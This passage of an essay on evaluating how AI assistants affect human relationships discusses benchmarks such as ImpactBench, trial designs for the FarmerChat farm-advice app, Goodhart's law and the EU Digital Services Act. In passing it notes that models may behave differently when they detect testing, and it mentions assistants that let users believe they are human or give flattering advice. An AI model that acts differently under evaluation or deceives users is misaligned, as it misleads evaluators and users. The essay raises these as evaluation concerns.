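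Other trials give reasons for caution. The four-week ChatGPT trial changed the chatbot's behaviour without significantly changing loneliness or socializing, and in the 15-minute experiments the warmest chatbot relieved loneliness most. EUDAIMONIA would probably lower a chatbot's score for some of that warmth. The lower score may be justified if warmth relieves loneliness at first but leaves people with fewer friends a year later, though nobody has shown that this happens.

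Validating all 809 metrics separately would take about 2.5 million people if each test had to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. So researchers would have to choose a few behaviours that are common, differ between models and are plausibly linked to people's relationships.

### Screening models before release

The main advantage of these benchmarks is speed. EUDAIMONIA added results for four models in the month they came out. By the time a year-long study of those models was finished, most people would have stopped using them. Simulated tests also need no volunteers, so researchers can test situations that would be unethical to create with real people, such as an assistant encouraging a distressed teenager to keep secrets from their parents.

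Testing before release matters because a change to a popular assistant reaches millions of people at once. In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) argue that proxies such as scripted scenarios, expert ratings and AI judges are useful at this stage, when there are no data on real users, but that validating them still requires data on what happens to users.

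Some behaviour is also wrong regardless of its measured effect. For example, an assistant shouldn't let a confused user believe it is human, and a developer doesn't need a trial to justify fixing that. Benchmarks are a good way to find such failures, and ImpactBench makes the failures easy to inspect because anyone can trace a score back to the conversations that produced it.

ImpactBench provides weaker support for a developer's claim that a model is good for people's relationships. It tests models without the memory, instructions and safeguards of a finished product, and its six-turn conversations can't show the effects of a year of use. Models may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. Training a model on the scores could make them uninformative, as often happens when a measure becomes a target.

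Developers could do much of the validation themselves. If a new version scores much better on social relationships than the old one, the company could randomly choose which users get it first. A few months later, it could ask both groups how often they had seen their friends. The two versions would differ in many ways, so the result couldn't validate any single metric. But if the company did this with every major release, it would learn whether higher scores tend to go with more contact between people.

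## Should relational measures count alongside capability and harm tests?

The case for giving relational measures a place beside capability and harm tests rests on five premises:

1. Assistants change relations among people enough to matter.
2. Existing tests miss these changes.
3. Researchers can measure the changes well enough, and soon enough for the results to be useful.
4. People agree sufficiently on which changes are improvements.
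5. Measuring would improve decisions, and developers wouldn't simply game the results.

The argument depends on all five. There is good evidence that existing tests miss changes in relationships, but hardly any evidence yet that measuring those changes would improve decisions.

### Small effects and very large numbers of users

Denton and colleagues at Google argue that assistants can change relations among people enough to matter. The main objection is that most measured effects are small or uncertain. Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by only 0.10 standard deviations, and factual help-seeking on Reddit held steady in the months after ChatGPT's release. Denton and colleagues also concede that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to a model's behaviour, because so much else affects people's lives.

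As with re-ranked feeds, though, a small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. ChatGPT's search function averages about 159 million monthly users in the European Union, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). If it led one in 200 of them to lose touch with a friend, nearly 800,000 people would be affected, and almost no trial is large enough to detect a change that small. That rate is hypothetical, and the same calculation would work for an imagined benefit. The calculation shows only that a null result from a few hundred volunteers doesn't rule out widespread harm.

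The premise that AI assistants affect relationships and communities is fairly secure for Stack Overflow, where questions have almost disappeared, and much less so for friendship and trust. That is enough to justify measuring these effects. Funding for measurement can't depend on first proving a large effect, because the proof would have to come from measurement. It would be fair to expect developers to provide much more evidence for an assistant with 100 million users than for one with 10,000.

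### A good answer can still replace a conversation

The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, says nobody has a credible way to evaluate what AI does to people's minds and communities. It worked for years on the harms of social media, and says there was solid evidence of them only after a generation had grown up with the platforms.

Relational measures would add to the checks that already exist. The Center for Humane Technology thinks developers almost certainly track worrying incidents and users' welfare internally, but a school choosing between two assistants can't use results that companies keep to themselves, and nobody outside can verify them. Newer benchmarks flag assistants that pose as a replacement for friends, but they flag only bad replies, so they would still miss the question that the payroll clerk never asked a colleague.

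### FarmerChat and the four-level playbook

The research organization IDinsight opposes abandoning randomized trials for AI. Its *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* reports that some people who work on social programmes want to abandon them because they think the trials are too slow. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), the work of 30 experts, also opposes abandoning them and recommends quick tests first and slow ones later. It divides evaluation into four levels: the model, the product, its users and its impact on their lives.

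FarmerChat, an app from the organization Digital Green, shows how the levels work. It answers farmers' questions about crops, livestock and pests by text, voice or photo. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, puts its reach at about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. The last column below lists relational questions that evaluators could add.

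| Level | What FarmerChat's evaluators have done | A relational question to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Raised recall (the share of correct responses the model retrieved) from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one crop benchmark | Does the app send farmers to a person when a problem needs a field visit? |
| Product | Raised completed sign-ups by 21% by dropping a long registration form | Do women use the app themselves, or through a husband's phone? |
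| User | Found that about seven in ten surveyed Kenyan users had acted on its advice | Whom else did farmers ask, and whom did they tell? |
| Impact | Started randomized trials | Do neighbours talk more or less, and do women have more say? |

The playbook already has a place for such questions at the user level, where even its minimum standard includes one early warning sign of harm. But it defines success by the development outcome a project pursues, such as income or health, so relational effects are measured only if someone writes them into the plan.

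Nobody knows whether FarmerChat leads neighbours to talk more or less. A farmer who photographs a diseased leaf may no longer need to ask a neighbour about it, or he may have something new to tell her. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), which covers a group of similar services, reports from interviews that farmers often passed the advice on to others. That is encouraging, but the interviews can't show whether those farmers would have talked just as much without an app.

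*Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2018) offers a way to find out. In that village trial, researchers trained selected farmers in a technique called pit planting, hoping they would spread it. The researchers then asked respondents whether they knew each of seven named people in the village, including the two trained farmers and some residents picked at random, and what they had discussed with them. They compared conversations with the trained farmers to conversations with similar, untrained farmers in other villages. FarmerChat's evaluators could use the same method and add the local extension worker, the adviser who visits farmers, to the list of names.

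Depending on its design, an app could make extension workers less necessary or save their visits for harder problems. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian service in which an extension officer checks each AI draft. In a survey, 36 farmers said they trusted the advice more because of this check and liked having a button to call the officer. The survey was tiny and had no comparison group, but a service like this at least gives farmers a reason to keep talking to the officer.

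Women make up 35% of FarmerChat's users. The Center for Global Development reports that low trust in a male-dominated sector makes women cautious about the app, though Kenyan women who use it are especially likely to recommend it. Agrilinks' *Leaping Gender Gaps* reports that most extension advisers are men, which leaves women short of information. An app might let a woman get advice without a male adviser but still leave her with no say over what her household plants. Evaluators could ask husbands and wives separately who chose this season's seed. They could also count who speaks at farmers' meetings, as observers did in Sierra Leone.

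Evaluators would need to choose the measure of inclusion in advance, because different measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a village has 100 men and 100 women. Before an advice app is introduced, 30 men and 10 women get advice in a season, and afterwards 60 men and 30 women do. Women's share of the people advised has risen from 25% to 33%, but the gap between men and women has grown from 20 people to 30.

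The Kenyan trial of FarmerChat runs from September 2025 to March 2027. It studies knowledge, use of new techniques, productivity and income, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*. An Ethiopian trial studies an app that farmers and extension workers both use, and continues until January 2028, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026). In trials like these, asking a few questions about who talks to whom would cost little compared with starting new trials.

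### When the model changes before the trial ends

The Kenyan trial runs for nineteen months, and the model behind FarmerChat may be very different by the end. The playbook gives evaluators two ways to handle this. They can freeze one version for the whole trial, which makes it clear what they tested, but the results may describe a product nobody uses any more. Or they can let the product change, record which version each person had, and keep a hold-out group that never gets it. This measures the effect of the service as people experience it, but makes it harder to tell which version caused which effect. The second option is usually better for relational outcomes, because habits such as asking a neighbour probably change over many versions.

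IDinsight suggests that evaluators run one full trial once the product is stable, then compare each new version with the last in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one version or the other. Evaluators would add each improvement to the original estimate and run a new trial when the product, its users or their circumstances have changed too much.

Adding up the results can go wrong when the outcome involves other people. In an invented example, farmers in villages without the app discuss farming with four neighbours a month, and farmers in villages with version A discuss it with three, so the app's effect is −1. Version B suggests checking its advice with someone who grows the same crop. The developer gives it to half the users in each village. They now talk to 3.6 neighbours, and users who still have version A talk to 3.3, because people with version B keep coming to ask them things.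 The A/B test shows a gain of 0.3, which makes the estimated effect of version B

−1 + 0.3 = −0.7.

But people with version B are only 0.4 below people in the villages without the app. The test missed part of the improvement because version B also helped the comparison group. Giving each version to whole villages would largely fix this, but the test would have to be bigger and slower.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of an AI system, not about AI in general. So researchers can measure relational changes well enough to guide decisions about a service that will run for years, but usually not in time to approve or block a particular model.

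### Close-knit groups and relationships worth leaving

Even with perfect measurements, people may disagree about which changes are good. More trust and mutual help sound like improvements, but a group can become closer by shutting others out. Suppose 80 established residents of a village and 20 newcomers share an irrigation channel. An assistant helps the established residents to organize, and they agree on a watering rota that leaves the newcomers off. Evaluators ask everyone whether people in the village help each other:

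| Share who say yes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Established residents (80) | 60% | 75% |
| Newcomers (20) | 40% | 20% |
| Whole village | 56% | 64% |

The village average rose by eight points even though the newcomers lost their water. Reporting the groups separately reveals this problem only if the evaluators surveyed the newcomers. The evaluators also have to judge that the established residents' gain doesn't make up for the newcomers' loss, and they can't settle that with statistics alone.

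Counting social contact has a similar flaw. A woman whose husband controls her money and her phone might use an assistant to plan how to leave him. She would then see less of him, and perhaps of his family and their shared friends, so a survey would record a loss. It would be better to ask whether people have the contact they want, can refuse contact they don't want, and feel safe. Interviewers would have to ask in private. Even then, people in bad relationships sometimes say they are satisfied because they have stopped expecting anything better.

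Customs differ as well. The South Korean diarists who gave up language models saw asking a person for help as an imposition, so colleagues asking each other fewer questions might seem considerate in their offices but cold in others. Measures chosen by each community will fit local life better, but developers won't be able to compare results between countries. A few common questions plus some local ones would be a workable compromise.

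Denton and colleagues raise the problem of paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. Users may prefer an assistant that evaluators consider bad for them, and standards of well-being vary between cultures. An adult who would rather ask ChatGPT than ring her brother is entitled to do so, and an assistant that kept telling her to ring him would be irritating. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because publishing a result doesn't force anyone to change, and many relational effects fall on someone other than the user. If flattering advice keeps her from apologizing to her brother, evaluators can count the effect on him without being paternalistic towards her.

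Measuring effects on other people creates a privacy problem, however. In the seven-name survey, 100 respondents would produce 700 reports about their neighbours, some of whom may never have used the app or agreed to take part. A developer could learn more by searching users' chats for mentions of friends and relatives. Designs that give the best evidence about relationships tend to need the most information about non-users. Evaluators can reduce the intrusion by asking for counts instead of names where possible, seeking consent from anyone they ask about in detail, and giving the developer only group totals.

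These difficulties rule out a single score for how good an assistant is for relationships. Evaluators could still use a short list of changes that people would regard as bad even if they have very different values or disagree about how many friends is ideal. Examples include having nobody to call in an emergency, losing a say in decisions that affect you, and being unable to leave someone who threatens you.

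### When a measure becomes a target

The Center for Humane Technology argues that "what gets measured gets fixed". Companies already compete to climb capability rankings, and the Center hopes that public scores for effects on people would lead to similar competition.

The objection to counting relational measures is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a developer gets credit for the share of users who contacted a friend in the past week. It adds a button that writes and sends a cheerful message to someone in the user's address book, and the share rises from 60% to 75%. The score improves without any more conversation between friends, because the assistant writes the messages and some of the friends' assistants write the replies.

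Denton and colleagues describe a similar case in recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos. The companies behind them first pursued clicks and views. When it became clear that these often conflicted with users' longer-term interests, many companies switched to long-term value. But they mostly measured that by whether people kept coming back, which people with a compulsive habit would also do.

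Relational measures can be gamed, but so can capability benchmarks. That risk is a reason to keep the developer from controlling relational measures, but not to reject them while keeping the benchmarks. Evaluators could ask users' friends whether they had really talked with the users, change some of the questions each year, and forbid training on the results. A survey of friends is harder to game than a judge model's score because the developer has to change what people experience, not just what the assistant writes.

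### Do the Civic AI measures cover relationships or governance?

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, propose a different protection against gaming. Their framework, which the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* sets out, applies the ethics of care to AI. It has six principles, from noticing people's needs to being ready to shut a system down, and each has one main public measure. Three of them come closest to relational outcomes:

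| Measure | What it is meant to show | An example for a farm advice app |
|---|---|---|
| Representation gap | Which affected groups are missing or badly under-represented | Women grow half the crops but rarely appear among the farmers whom developers consult |
| Trust after a failure ("trust-under-loss") | Whether people affected by a bad outcome find the system more trustworthy after an attempt at repair | The app recommends the wrong spray, and the developer compensates the farmers |
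| Cross-group endorsement ("bridge index") | Whether different groups take part in shared decisions and support them | Upstream and downstream farmers both back a watering schedule |

Each community sets a "good enough" threshold for each measure, and a developer that reaches it has nothing to gain from raising the score further. But a developer just below the threshold can gain a lot from a little gaming. If a community asks for 70% and a developer has 68%, the difference may be sampling error, since a survey of 400 people has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. It also matters who sets the threshold. In the villages of Sierra Leone, chiefs and elders might well have decided that two women speaking at a meeting was good enough.

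These are mostly measures of governance. The representation gap is about whom the people running a system listen to. Trust after a failure is trust in the system, and farmers could come to trust an app more while trusting each other less. Cross-group endorsement comes closest to a relational outcome, but people can support the same decision without ever speaking, as members of the Habermas Machine's groups did. The other three measures cover whether an organization keeps its promises, whether its decisions pass audits and whether it could hand over or close the system safely. Tang and Green's "relational health" is broader than relational outcomes because it also includes relationships between people and AI.

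The measures are still useful because they help with the disagreement over what counts as better. A community that has closed its representation gap is better able to decide which relationships an assistant should protect. It would then need to survey people about those relationships separately.

### Developers, funders and public buyers

Developers could act on relational results most directly, by changing how they train a model or delaying a wider release. Denton and colleagues say that long-term evidence usually arrives after development and rarely influences training. A developer would therefore have to plan the study along with the release, and decide beforehand what result would make it change its training or release plans.

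The playbook is meant to help funders and policymakers define good evaluation and encourage the projects they support to follow it. A ministry buying a farm advice service could go further and require in the contract a village-by-village rollout with a survey of neighbours and extension workers. It should also pay for the survey, or only the largest suppliers will be able to bid.

### The EU duty to assess effects on civic discourse

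Regulators can require developers to carry out an assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year and to reduce those risks. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) quotes the part of the Act closest to relational outcomes, which covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes".

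The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The duties that come with this designation apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so OpenAI's first assessment under them is still to come.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT is covered by its designation under the EU's Digital Services Act. If someone asks about a plan to close the High Street, the duty clearly applies when ChatGPT searches the web, but less clearly when it answers from what it learned in training. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation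 Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case that the chat function is a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess too. Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between Search and Platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, an assistant inside a service that the Commission has already designated, as Grok is inside X, can come under the Act through that service.

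Even on the broadest reading, the duty covers only some relational outcomes. Hostility between parties and the quality of public discussion could count as civic discourse, and severe loneliness might count as serious harm to mental well-being. The Act probably doesn't cover the effects on a colleague who no longer gets any questions or a brother who never gets an apology. It also requires companies to look only for negative effects, so an assistant that brought neighbours together would get no credit.

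Some of these limits have good reasons behind them. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators, warns that civic discourse is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes debate unpleasant or adversarial. People in a democracy have to tolerate views they dislike, and any remedy must respect freedom of expression. A regulator that rewarded assistants for making political discussion more agreeable could discourage legitimate criticism.

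Experience with other companies suggests that a legal duty alone doesn't produce good measurement. The civil society groups Liberties and EPD reviewed the risk reports that Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in late 2025. Their review, *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), found that the companies concentrated on elections and on bad actors such as foreign propagandists, and paid little attention to their own designs. The reports listed many remedies but gave no baseline figures, counterfactual or measurable outcomes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the remedies worked. The European Board for Digital Services has not filled this gap, since it states that its yearly report is not guidance on how to comply.

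The Act nevertheless requires companies to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to affect the risks. According to the Act's preamble, they should also, where appropriate, involve users and other groups their services might affect. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study these risks. They could examine, for instance, how ChatGPT's answers to political questions changed after an update. But OpenAI has no record of what users then said to their neighbours, so the researchers would have to ask the users and neighbours.
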